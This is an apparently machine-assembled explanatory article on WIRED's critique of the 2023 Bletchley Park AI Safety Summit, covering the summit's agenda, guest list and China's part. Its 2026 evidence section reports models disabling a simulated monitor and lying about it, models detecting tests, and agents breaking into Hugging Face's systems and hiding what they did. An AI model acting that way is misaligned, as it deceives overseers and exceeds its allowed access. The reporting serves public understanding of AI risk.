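# Peter Guest's WIRED coverage of the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

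## Who is Peter Guest, and what did he report about the summit?

The British government held the AI Safety Summit, an international conference on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the estate in Milton Keynes where codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Ministers, company heads and researchers attended, and 28 countries and the European Union agreed a non-binding statement on AI risk, the Bletchley Declaration. In October 2023, the American technology magazine WIRED published an article about the summit headlined "Britain's Big AI Summit Is a Doom-Obsessed Mess". Its presumed author is Peter Guest, a journalist who edited business coverage for WIRED in London until late that year.

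### Guest's career

Guest has a physics degree from Imperial College London and reported on business and development before he covered technology. Devex, a news organisation for aid professionals, reported in an early profile, *Peter Guest*, that in 2010 he led the creation of a publication on the Millennium Development Goals, the United Nations' anti-poverty targets. The work involved persuading heads of government and Nobel Prize-winning economists to write essays. He was a staff writer at CNBC.com before he became UK business editor of The Huffington Post. He also ran *This Is Africa*, a Financial Times magazine, according to *Guest named enterprise editor of Rest of World* (Roush, 2021), a notice on a trade site for business journalists.

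Guest then edited cover stories for the Nikkei Asian Review (now Nikkei Asia) in Tokyo. In August 2020 he joined Rest of World, a publication about the effects of technology outside the West, as its Southeast Asia editor. Seven months later he was promoted to enterprise editor, working with freelance reporters on long, heavily researched projects. In 2022 he received two prizes, one from the Society of Publishers in Asia for his technology reporting and a Fetisov Journalism Award in the civil rights category. On its grantee page, *Peter Guest*, the Rainforest Journalism Fund says he covers the intersection of human rights, the environment and technology.

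Sources differ on Guest's title at WIRED. *Guest departs Wired for Coda Story* (Roush, 2023) lists him as "acting business editor", while Coda Story's staff page, *Peter Guest*, lists him as business editor. He joined Coda as senior editor in December 2023, about six weeks after the summit, and has since left. Somewhere on Earth, a technology podcast he co-hosts, describes him on its contributor page, *Peter Guest*, as a freelance journalist in the UK.

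Much of this work concerned how technology already affects people, often in countries with little say over its design. Many of the summit's critics shared this concern. But Guest's career alone doesn't establish his views on the summit, and none of these profiles mentions the WIRED article or any later comment by him on the summit or British AI policy.

### Why Rishi Sunak called the summit

The idea of a British AI summit was five years old when Rishi Sunak, prime minister from October 2022 to July 2024, took it up. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee proposed that Britain bring governments together in London by the end of 2019 to discuss the ethical use of AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes the proposal in its history of British AI regulation. The committee's priorities were very different from those of the later summit. It had considered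 superintelligent machines and set them aside because it thought the real opportunities and risks were of "a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". It worried about biased algorithms, privacy and the market power of a few large companies.

British policy reflected that view for years. A Commons committee raised bias in AI systems in 2016. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked the United Nations in 2019 whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", but this led to no policy. His government's National AI Strategy of 2021 dealt mainly with bias, opaque decisions and disruption to jobs. It discussed potential catastrophes only in a section near the end, which proposed future work.

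OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few weeks after Sunak took office, and by early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users. The government initially focused on growth. In a March 2023 white paper, it said it was too early to regulate foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which developers build products such as chatbots. Sunak also put £100 million into a taskforce whose stated purpose was to develop Britain's own capabilities and spread the use of safe models.

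Opinion outside government was changing faster. Around the time of the white paper, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking developers to pause training for six months on any system larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, said in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology who had just left Google to speak freely, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

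All three chief executives met Sunak that month. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the executives discussed with him how severe the existential risk was and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. In June he announced one. He said he wanted Britain to be both the intellectual home and the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. The government also turned its taskforce towards safety and appointed a new head, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had signed the letter calling for a pause.

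The summit grew out of a conversation about extreme risk that included the heads of the companies concerned. This helps to explain why people who worked on discrimination or employment felt that others had settled the subject before they heard of the event. It does not make the risk unreal or the summit a company project. Sunak had his own reasons, including a weak economy and the wish for a distinctive British role after Brexit, and academics with no product to sell had signed the same sentence. Ritchie and colleagues are close to these events, since they wrote their history for the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Markus Anderljung was the lead author of a 2023 paper that helped to establish the phrase "frontier AI regulation". Their chronology rests on public documents and press reports and is safe to use, but their judgement that the summit was a landmark deserves more caution.

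Sunak set out his case in a speech at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, on 26 October 2023, six days before the summit opened. He said that only the developers of the most advanced models were testing them, and that the country should not rely on companies "marking their own homework". He also talked about humanity losing control of AI completely, and about extinction. Heale (2023) wrote in The Spectator that day, in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, that "Dr Doom" seemed an apt nickname for the prime minister at certain points.

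Yet in the same speech Sunak promised "not to rush to regulate", since he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand. Because he gave the gravest possible warning but proposed very little law, he was open to attack both from people who thought the warning overblown and from people who took it seriously and wanted rules. He has since dropped much of the alarm. In November 2025 he told a Bloomberg columnist that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate", because companies were volunteering their models for testing in London. Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, sees this as a considerable softening. His tone has softened, but he had been reluctant to legislate all along.

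### Frontier AI, existential risk and near-term harms

At the summit, the UK government used *frontier AI* to mean highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Because this definition is relative and sets no threshold for size or danger, a model can be at the frontier one year and well behind it the next. The systems that delegates had in mind in November 2023 dropped out of the category long ago.

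Others defined frontier AI differently. The academic paper "Frontier AI Regulation" applied the term to models that might have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or a biological attack. For a related category in their AI Act, European Union legislators set a threshold of more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating point operations, or elementary arithmetical steps, during training. Only a handful of models had passed that threshold when they proposed it. All these definitions were attractive because they let a government focus on a few very large systems and leave most AI companies alone. Critics objected that such rules would concentrate power in the few companies that built those systems, and that they directed attention to speculative dangers.

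*Existential risk* is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. This is the "doom" in WIRED's headline, a word that was already in use. In the same month, Schneier on Security (2023), the blog of the security specialist Bruce Schneier, used "doomsayers" for people who fear that a superintelligent, ungovernable AI could wipe out humanity, and identified them with the AI safety community. The post compared their scenarios to science fiction but accepted that they were sincere. People in that community speak of safety or catastrophic risk. "Doom" is mostly a word others use for it, so WIRED's headline takes a position by using it.

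*Near-term harms* are harms from AI already in use, such as discrimination, job losses and disinformation. According to an August article in the Taipei Times (2023), a growing number of critics complained that an "obsession with extinction" drew attention away from problems like data theft and biased algorithms. They blamed longtermism, a philosophy popular in Silicon Valley that gives great moral weight to people in the distant future. One critic, Emile Torres, was a former longtermist who considered the philosophy itself dangerous.

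"Near-term" is a loose label, because many people who fear a catastrophe expect it within years. The two groups differ mostly in the kind of evidence they can offer. Researchers can count the victims of a biased hiring tool, while the case for existential risk depends on what more capable systems might do and how much weight to give a disaster that has never happened. The main dispute about the summit was whether its agenda balanced the two groups' concerns fairly.

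### The article and its headline

The strongest independent evidence of the WIRED article comes from a newsletter published by Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for the public to have more say over data. On 27 October 2023, its *Data Policy Digest* (2023) quoted the article's headline in a round-up of opinion on the summit's prospects and added "tell us what you really think, eh Wired?" The article was therefore out at least five days before the summit began. The newsletter did not name the article's author. Guest's job and location are consistent with his having written it, but the published profiles of him do not link him to this article, and his authorship has not been independently confirmed.

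Only the headline of the article was available for this account, so its arguments, interviews and evidence do not appear here. Guest may not have written the headline, since magazine editors commonly write headlines for their reporters' work.

It contains two claims. "Mess" means that the organisers had done their job badly, and "doom-obsessed" means that they had focused on catastrophe at the expense of everything else. Either could be true without the other. Both claims are in the present tense, but the summit had not yet taken place, so they can only have been a judgement on the preparations and the stated aims.

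Connected by Data noted in the same issue that Politico, the political news site, had also described disorder, writing of "shambolic organisation". The reporting of that month gives some idea why. Politico reported on 3 October that Britain might set up an AI Safety Institute. A week later The Guardian reported that the focus was not on a single new institution. On 17 October Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, played down talk of a global regulator but would not rule out an institute, and two days later the Financial Times expected a global advisory group. On the morning of 26 October Politico reported that leaked drafts of the summit's communiqué showed a setback for plans for an international research body. A few hours later Sunak announced the institute and proposed an international panel of experts to report on the state of the science. The government had still not published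 a list of attendees.

Some of this was ordinary diplomacy, in which governments float ideas and drop them, and journalists see only the leaks. By then the organisers had also published the programme, held four preparatory events with bodies such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute, and issued a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Despite its talk of a shambles, Politico thought Sunak might still achieve a diplomatic coup.

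Others had expressed scepticism before WIRED did. The Oxford Internet Institute published McBride's (2023) *Why the UK AI Safety Summit will fail to be meaningful* on 29 September, more than a month before the event. The 16 November issue of Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) lists many other articles from before the summit and notes that they tended to focus on excluded voices, the concentration on frontier AI and geopolitical manoeuvring. A Guardian headline said the summit looked slick but set off alarm bells on closer inspection, and PoliticsHome, a Westminster news site, reported that key players remained unconvinced. Connected by Data was not neutral, since it had helped coordinate an open letter criticising the summit for leaving out workers and communities. Its list is good evidence that the complaints were widespread, but much weaker evidence that they were fair.

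The same list also includes the WIRED report "World Powers Say They Want to Contain AI. They're Also Racing to Advance It" among the reactions to the summit. It is listed without a byline, so there is no sound basis for attributing it to Guest.

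## Was the agenda too focused on extreme risks?

WIRED's "doom-obsessed" criticism was about the summit's agenda, which the government had already published. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction last updated the day before the event, limited the summit to two kinds of risk from frontier AI and a few specialised systems that might be dangerous. *Misuse* meant people using AI to help with biological attacks, cyberattacks or interference with critical systems. *Loss of control* meant advanced systems no longer acting in line with human values and intentions.

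Officials defined AI safety broadly enough to include psychological and economic harm to a single person, and they listed misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation as wider risks to society. But they thought these were better handled through the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe, the G7's Hiroshima process and the domestic work announced in the March 2023 white paper. They argued that the summit should add to these efforts instead of duplicating them, and that the speed of frontier development made a separate conversation urgent.

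The programme was a little wider than the stated scope. Delegates spent the first day in eight roundtables, four on risks and four on what to do about them. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) gives the conclusions of each.

| Roundtable | One of its conclusions |
|---|---|
| Misuse of frontier AI | GPT-4 and similar models made attacks slightly easier for unsophisticated attackers |
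| Unpredictable advances | Nobody can withdraw an openly released model that turns out to be dangerous |
| Loss of control | Current models posed no existential risk, but nobody could rule it out for future ones |
| Integration into society | Known systems already threatened democracy, human rights and equality |
| What developers should do | Companies had to improve their safety policies within months, not years |
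| What national policymakers should do | Existing harms needed attention as well as emerging ones |
| What the international community should do | Cooperation should help to narrow global inequalities |
| What scientists should do | The companies selling AI should have to prove it safe |

Three of the four risk sessions were about what advanced models might do. The fourth, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, covered crime, elections and inequality. Its participants used the language of extreme risk, calling the social risks of known systems "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". In its closing statement as chair, the UK government recorded "substantive discussion" of AI's wider effects on society but singled out misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as particularly pressing. Near-term harms were therefore on the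 agenda but ranked lower. These are the host's summaries, and they don't show how much time or energy delegates gave to each subject.

### Did catastrophe crowd out near-term harms?

Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, made the best-known version of this complaint in a speech at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day. She described an old man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Michael Frank considered this a diplomatic version of what many sceptics were saying. Some civil society groups went further and argued that powerful companies had co-opted the idea of AI safety.

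Part of the suspicion concerned the word "frontier". In July 2023, four AI companies set up an industry body and defined frontier models as ones that *exceed* the most advanced existing models. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called this "an undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. The government's definition also included models that only *match* the most advanced ones, so it covered the best systems already on sale, though probably not Harris's healthcare algorithm. Many of the systems that decide who gets a benefit, a loan or a job interview are specialised and fairly simple, and no definition of frontier AI would include them.

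In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Huw Price (2023), a Cambridge philosopher who had helped run the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied to a similar complaint from the journal *Nature* rather than from critics of the summit. In a 2023 editorial, the journal's editors had urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI posed risks today. Price starts from a rule of risk management: the worse a possible outcome is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the real figure was closer to one in 100. For a technology that might threaten the whole species, Price suggests the accident rate of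 commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Anyone who wants to set the danger aside therefore has to be extremely confident, and Price doubts that the dismissive experts have earned such confidence.

The obvious objection is that this rule would let any sufficiently lurid story dominate policy. Price accepts that this could be a problem, but says it isn't one for AI because experts' estimates of the probability of disaster are far from tiny. His argument depends heavily on those estimates, which are judgements rather than observed frequencies and vary widely between experts. Price replies that policymakers often have nothing better to work with and can't avoid choosing. That is a good reason to keep extreme risks on the agenda, but it doesn't settle how much of the agenda they should take up.

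Price also asked why anyone should have to choose between the two kinds of risk. Early decisions about a technology limit later ones, so the risks are connected, and he thought it self-defeating to focus on one and exclude the other. *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well* (Price and Connelly, 2023), a letter published in *Nature* the month before the summit, makes the same case. This argument supports holding a session on loss of control at Bletchley, but it supports leaving out bias and job losses only if somebody else was dealing with them.

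CSIS gives the government some credit on this question. Frank called the scope "precise" and reported officials' explanation that existing forums either dealt mainly with other aspects of AI or consisted of advanced economies. Nine of the countries at Bletchley, including China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, were not represented in the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership. A conversation about frontier models that included those countries was new, and Frank judged the summit a substantive contribution overall.

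The same fact also counts against the government, which had left discrimination and automation largely to forums that did not include Kenya and Nigeria. The domestic half of its answer was not much stronger, since the white paper had concluded that it was too early to regulate foundation models. Frank himself thought policymakers were underestimating how sceptical workers, artists and civil rights groups had become.

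The Bletchley Declaration was broader than the summit's official scope. It stressed that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", but it also recognised effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. Signing such a sentence commits a government to very little, but the sentence is hard to reconcile with the idea that the organisers cared only about catastrophe. So is the discussion paper they commissioned for delegates, in which the UK government listed social harms alongside misuse and loss of control.

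A two-day meeting on a narrow subject is weak evidence that other risks are being neglected. People hold conferences on pandemics without neglecting heart disease. The more serious complaint was that extreme risks would absorb political attention for years, but internationally they did not. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, policymakers had moved away from existential risk by the Paris summit in February 2025, 15 months after Bletchley.

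### McBride's case that the summit would not matter

Keegan McBride, an Oxford lecturer, predicted in September 2023 that the summit would fail to be meaningful. One of his reasons was its focus on existential risk. He thought the idea that AI would soon end the world was "not grounded in reality", and he blamed the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money and effort into AI risk. His two other reasons would have applied to a summit on any AI topic.

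McBride thought international agreement was unlikely whatever the agenda, because governments wanted AI for their own strategic advantage, the technology was changing quickly, and relations between the major powers were bad. Existing bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI had achieved little, and he saw no reason why a new meeting would do better. He also thought Britain was a minor player. Only a few companies and states could build the largest models, most of them in the United States or China, and President Biden would probably stay away. The White House had already obtained voluntary promises from leading companies to test their models for biological and cyber risks before release, and McBride wondered what was left for the summit to do.

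His view of the Global Partnership is a problem for both sides. If the existing forums were ineffective, the government was wrong to rely on them for bias and job losses. But adding those subjects to the Bletchley programme might have pleased the summit's critics without helping much, because he saw the obstacle as politics rather than the choice of topic.

### Campaigners who wanted more about extinction

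Some people thought the summit might be too timid. Andrea Miotti, who worked for the campaign group Control AI and the AI company Conjecture, welcomed its emphasis on extinction and called it crucial. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), which was written before the summit, set out three possible results. The summit would be "insufficient" if governments endorsed voluntary measures and let companies keep building larger models. It would be "adequate" if everyone present acknowledged that continued frontier development posed an extinction risk and agreed in principle to limit it, and "excellent" if they agreed on concrete limits.

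Miotti wanted a worldwide ban on training any model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the European Union's threshold, except inside a single international laboratory. Below that limit, companies building potentially dangerous models would have to show that those models were safe before going ahead. He objected to the policies that companies were writing for themselves because they let development continue until a test found something alarming. He contrasted this with other high-risk industries, where the company has to make the case for safety first.

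By Miotti's standard, Bletchley fell short. Participants in the loss-of-control session concluded only that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future systems, which falls well short of acknowledging one. Some of his ideas were discussed, however. The same session raised the possibility of pausing some aspects of frontier development, and participants in the scientists' session wanted the burden of proof to stay with the companies. Miotti also cited YouGov polls in which 82 per cent of respondents preferred to slow AI development down. The figures came from his own organisation and another advocacy group, so they should be treated with some caution, but they suggest that worry about advanced AI extended well beyond a few technologists and Sunak's advisers. For campaigners like Miotti, the problem was that governments discussed catastrophe but did little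 to prevent it.

### How the evidence had changed by 2026

In November 2023, the loss-of-control session described existing systems as "relatively easily controlled". They needed a human to prompt them, usually failed when they had to plan towards a goal, and could do little in the outside world. That description is now badly out of date.

The fullest assessment since then is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second full edition of a scientific review that grew out of the summit. More than 100 experts contributed, and it covers evidence up to the end of November 2025. The biggest change was in misuse. In one major competition, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software, placing it in the top 5 per cent of more than 400 mostly human teams. An AI developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models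 to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in an intrusion. It was still unclear whether AI had made cyberattacks more frequent or more damaging overall, since better detection could explain some of the apparent increase.

The attackers included groups linked to states, which the summit had not planned to discuss. *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, a UK government press release from before the event, covered misuse only by non-state actors. CSIS noted the omission at the time and pointed out that many people working on AI and cybersecurity in the United States saw China as a major concern. The limit was probably good diplomacy because China was attending, but it made the agenda too narrow on this point even for someone who cared only about extreme risks.

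The evidence on biological weapons is harder to interpret. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Bengio and colleagues found it difficult to say how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still protect the public.

On loss of control, the review reported laboratory experiments in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it. Models had also become better at recognising when they were being tested, which makes the tests less reliable. Even so, the review concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently. Expert opinion still ranged from considering such an outcome implausible to considering extinction a real possibility.

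Part of that assessment was out of date within months. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, examined the case. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) found that three conditions for losing control had occurred together outside a laboratory: a goal that people had not intended, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The immediate lesson was about basic cybersecurity, which someone had overlooked, but the panel was more worried that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide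 what they have done.

People stopped the agents, and the panel did not predict a severe loss of control. The incident is an example of the kind of risk the Bletchley programme covered, but it does not show that AI will cause human extinction. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the international review, also co-chairs the UN panel, so agreement between the two carries less weight than agreement between unconnected groups would. Even so, it would now be hard to argue that loss of control was a frivolous subject for a summit in 2023.

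Near-term harms have also continued. Bengio and colleagues found that the use of AI for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented. Studies in the United States and Denmark found no effect on total employment, but others found fewer jobs for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. The review also gives an example of the connection Price had in mind. People who rely on AI tools tend to accept the output without checking it enough, and some researchers fear that this habit will leave them less able to supervise more powerful systems. The effect on whole societies is still speculative.

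Some groups that work on present harms have come to a similar position from the other side of the debate. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch said in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that it took long-term risks seriously but objected when superintelligence received outsized attention while existing models already needed urgent regulation.

The division of labour that the British government proposed in 2023 is also more credible now. The 2025 international review covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition left them out, partly because the UN panel would deal with broader concerns. The panel's first general report, published in July 2026, examined human rights, democracy, the economy and child safety as well as security, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel's findings go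 to every UN member state, including the countries that had no seat in the forums Britain relied on in 2023.

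## Who was invited, who was left out, and why did China's presence matter?

The summit's narrow agenda made a short guest list easier to defend. On 23 October 2023 Paul Scully, a technology minister, told Parliament that the summit needed "a small but international discussion" with about 100 participants. He was answering a question about BGI Group, a Chinese genetics company, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He didn't say whether ministers had invited the company, only that they had considered national security when choosing guests. The UK government later estimated that about 150 people took part over the two days.

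### Who was on the list

The official list of attendees, last updated the day before the summit, has 120 entries and names organisations but not people. Officials put academia and civil society under one heading, but the table separates them. It counts universities, parts of universities, national academies and research institutes as academic, and charities, think tanks, campaign groups and private funders as civil society. It counts each entry separately, so Oxford counts three times and Google twice.

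| Group | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, not counting the British hosts | 27 | China, Kenya, Ukraine, United States |
| Companies and industry bodies | 40 | OpenAI, Tencent, techUK |
| Academic bodies | 25 | Chinese Academy of Sciences, Stanford University |
| Civil society groups | 18 | Ada Lovelace Institute, Future of Life Institute |
| Others listed with academia and civil society | 3 | A state research funder, an African human rights commission, a company's research arm |
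| Multilateral organisations | 7 | OECD, UNESCO |

A different rule would move a few entries to a different row. Some entries in the industry group, for instance, were not ordinary companies. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 34 technology companies among the 40 and found that half of the 40 were headquartered in the United States. The list also records who had accepted rather than who attended. When a Labour MP asked for names in January 2024, the UK government replied that it had listed those who confirmed beforehand and promised more detail later.

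The civil society groups came from both sides of the argument about extreme risks. They included the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, which had published the two best-known warnings of 2023, as well as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which are known for their work on corporate power and biased systems.

The guest list was weaker on geography. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) called the presence of low- and middle-income countries remarkable, but hardly any researchers or campaigners from those countries attended alongside their governments. Of the 46 entries listed under academia and civil society, only the African Commission on Human and People's Rights and the National University of Córdoba in Argentina were based in Africa or Latin America.

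### The open letter

On 30 October, two days before the summit, critics of the guest list published an open letter to Sunak. Its organisers were Connected by Data, the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group and the TUC, the federation to which most British trade unions belong. They announced more than 100 signatories, but in one place the figure covered only organisations and in another it also included experts and campaigners.

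The signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty and several large British unions. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* also names the International Trade Union Confederation, whose affiliates have 191 million members. Some signatories had advised the government. Tabitha Goldstaub had chaired its AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, had been interim chair of the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

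They complained that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI" while the companies building frontier systems tried to shape the rules. Their examples were people fired or unfairly profiled for a loan by an algorithm, and small businesses and artists squeezed out by big technology companies. They wanted those most exposed to such harms to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at Bletchley and in the work that followed. They did not ask Sunak to cancel the event, and they did not propose a specific law or number of places.

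The government doesn't appear to have published a direct reply. The closest thing to one is a summary of its consultations, which it updated the next day. Officials acknowledged that places were limited and said they had heard from hundreds of people and organisations through 24 events, most with a minister present. Participants had raised job losses, discrimination and disinformation. The government's six named partners for the programme included the Royal Society and the technology trade association techUK, but no union or campaign group.

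Michelle Donelan defended the guest list in the Commons a week after the summit, as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records. Labour MP Kevin Brennan asked why she had excluded the creative industries. She answered that a two-day meeting about frontier AI could not include everybody and pointed to the roundtables ministers had held with the sector beforehand. Scottish National Party MPs made the same complaint about the devolved governments. Donelan told them that AI was not a devolved matter and that the British government had represented the people of Scotland.

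The letter was right about workers, since techUK had a place at the summit and no trade union did. Its description of civil society involvement as "selective and limited" also fits the list, on which such groups made up 18 of 120 entries. They were not shut out, though. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) names Mozilla and AI Now as signatories, and both had places. The government had mostly chosen groups that study AI over groups that represent the people it affects. That choice is defensible for a technical discussion of dangerous models, but much less so for the roundtable on how AI would change society.

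The charge that Big Tech dominated is harder to test. Companies and industry bodies, many of them small, made up a third of the entries, slightly fewer than academic and civil society bodies together. But the number of organisations is a poor measure of influence, because a company that can grant or refuse access to its models has more bargaining power than a university department.

Some of those left out organised their own events. Connected by Data recruited 11 members of the public to follow the AI Fringe, a week of public discussions held alongside the summit. The group then made seven recommendations.

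### What attendees thought

Helen Margetts, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, attended the first day with low expectations because of the focus on existential risk. In *Professor Helen Margetts shares her insights on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), she says it still felt important. She found the range of organisations "truly impressive" and thought the roundtables, with 35 delegates each, produced some meaningful discussion. Everyone agreed on the need for international cooperation, but delegates argued for at least eight different organisations to lead it.

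Margetts was less impressed by speakers who kept repeating that science fiction had become science fact, a phrase Donelan would use again in the Commons. She also called herself "one of the very few academics" present, which is hard to reconcile with the 25 academic bodies on the list, unless many stayed away or she meant a narrower group.

Amba Kak, the executive director of AI Now, attended both days of the summit and on the second told government leaders and company executives that she was one of "woefully few civil society voices in the room". According to *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak* (2023), she spoke mainly about concentration of power. She argued that the push for ever larger models strengthens the few companies that control chips, cloud computing and data by increasing demand for those resources. Her presence shows that a prominent critic could put this argument to the people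 she was criticising. It also supports her complaint about the lack of civil society voices, because she was describing the smaller and more senior part of the summit.

Twelve civil society organisations and experts who attended issued a joint statement on the first day. They called on governments to enforce existing laws and require independent testing of AI systems. They also warned that they could not speak for everyone because the organisers had invited only "a small subset" of the groups working on AI. Marietje Schaake, who had chaired the roundtable on society, signed the statement. So did the research programme Responsible AI UK, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). Jack Stilgoe, who helped to lead that programme's policy work, had warned that civil society might be excluded, but he told PoliticsHome that he was "pleasantly surprised"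 by the diversity of voices.

### The dispute over inviting China

The angriest criticism from Sunak's own party was about his invitation to China. Relations with China were already poor. Britain had barred Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, from its 5G network and had joined its allies in blaming Chinese state-backed hackers for a global attack on Microsoft's email software in 2021. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) gives both as background to the invitation.

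Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, said she was "deeply disturbed" by his invitation to China and asked him to withdraw it. She argued that Beijing used technology to oppress millions of people, saw AI as a means of state control and would not keep to anything agreed at such a summit. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said the government's stance on China "smells of appeasement". But Bob Seely, a Conservative who had pressed for a tougher China policy, told Forrest and Devlin (2023), in *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China*, that the invitation was "broadly good news", although he saw a risk that China would learn what everyone else was doing and then go its own way.

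Sunak replied that there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers. Garfinkel and Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI had made a similar case before the summit in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, which called the summit a possibly "critical and fleeting opportunity" to bring China into global AI governance.

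Sunak had the stronger argument. If a frontier model can help someone make a biological weapon, it matters little which country trained it, and an agreement among allies would cover only some of the developers. Truss's point about compliance would have been a strong objection to a treaty that relied on trust, but it was weaker against a non-binding statement, because Britain risked little by agreeing to a text that gave China few commitments to break.

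### What the Chinese delegation did

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, led the delegation. The UK government's list also included Alibaba, Tencent, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI, a Beijing group that works on AI safety. It did not include Baidu, which made China's best-known rival to ChatGPT at the time.

Wu spoke at the opening session, where he shared the stage with Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary. He said China was willing to "enhance dialogue and communication in AI safety", NBC DFW reported. His delegation also called for developing countries to have a larger role in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*.

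Other parts of the speech were less conciliatory. Wu defended the open release of AI models, which benefits Chinese developers, and said that all nations had the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, took this as a reference to American limits on selling advanced chips to China, which the United States had tightened two weeks earlier. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) quotes Drexel's view that the United States had declared "something close to economic war".

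China signed the Bletchley Declaration that day, but its part in the second day is less clear. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told Bloomberg TV on Wednesday that some sessions were for like-minded countries and "it might not be appropriate for China to join". Wu did not appear in Thursday's official handshakes or group photograph. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reported that his ministry announced on Friday that he had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day. The British government would not comment.

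Both accounts could be true. Sunak held a small meeting that day for a group he called like-minded, while Donelan was due to lead separate talks between ministers, and Wu may have attended only hers. Donelan told the Commons that Thursday's agreement on testing new models before release was "truly a game changer", but China did not back it, and its ministry declined to explain why.

Several of the Chinese academics at the summit had signed a statement on AI's "existential risk to humanity", calling for stricter measures than those in the declaration or President Biden's new executive order on AI. Meyer (2023) reported this in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer*, citing the Financial Times, and noted that the statement was not China's official position. Andrew Yao, one of China's most famous computer scientists, also co-wrote a 26 October paper calling for tighter regulation of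 advanced AI. It is not clear whether this paper is the statement the academics signed.

Drexel suspected that the paper's Chinese authors had cleared it with officials, since Beijing does not usually welcome petitions. He thought officials might have approved it out of real concern, or to give Chinese developers time to catch up. This is guesswork, but the signatures are further evidence that people outside the West were worried too.

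### Did China's attendance lead to anything?

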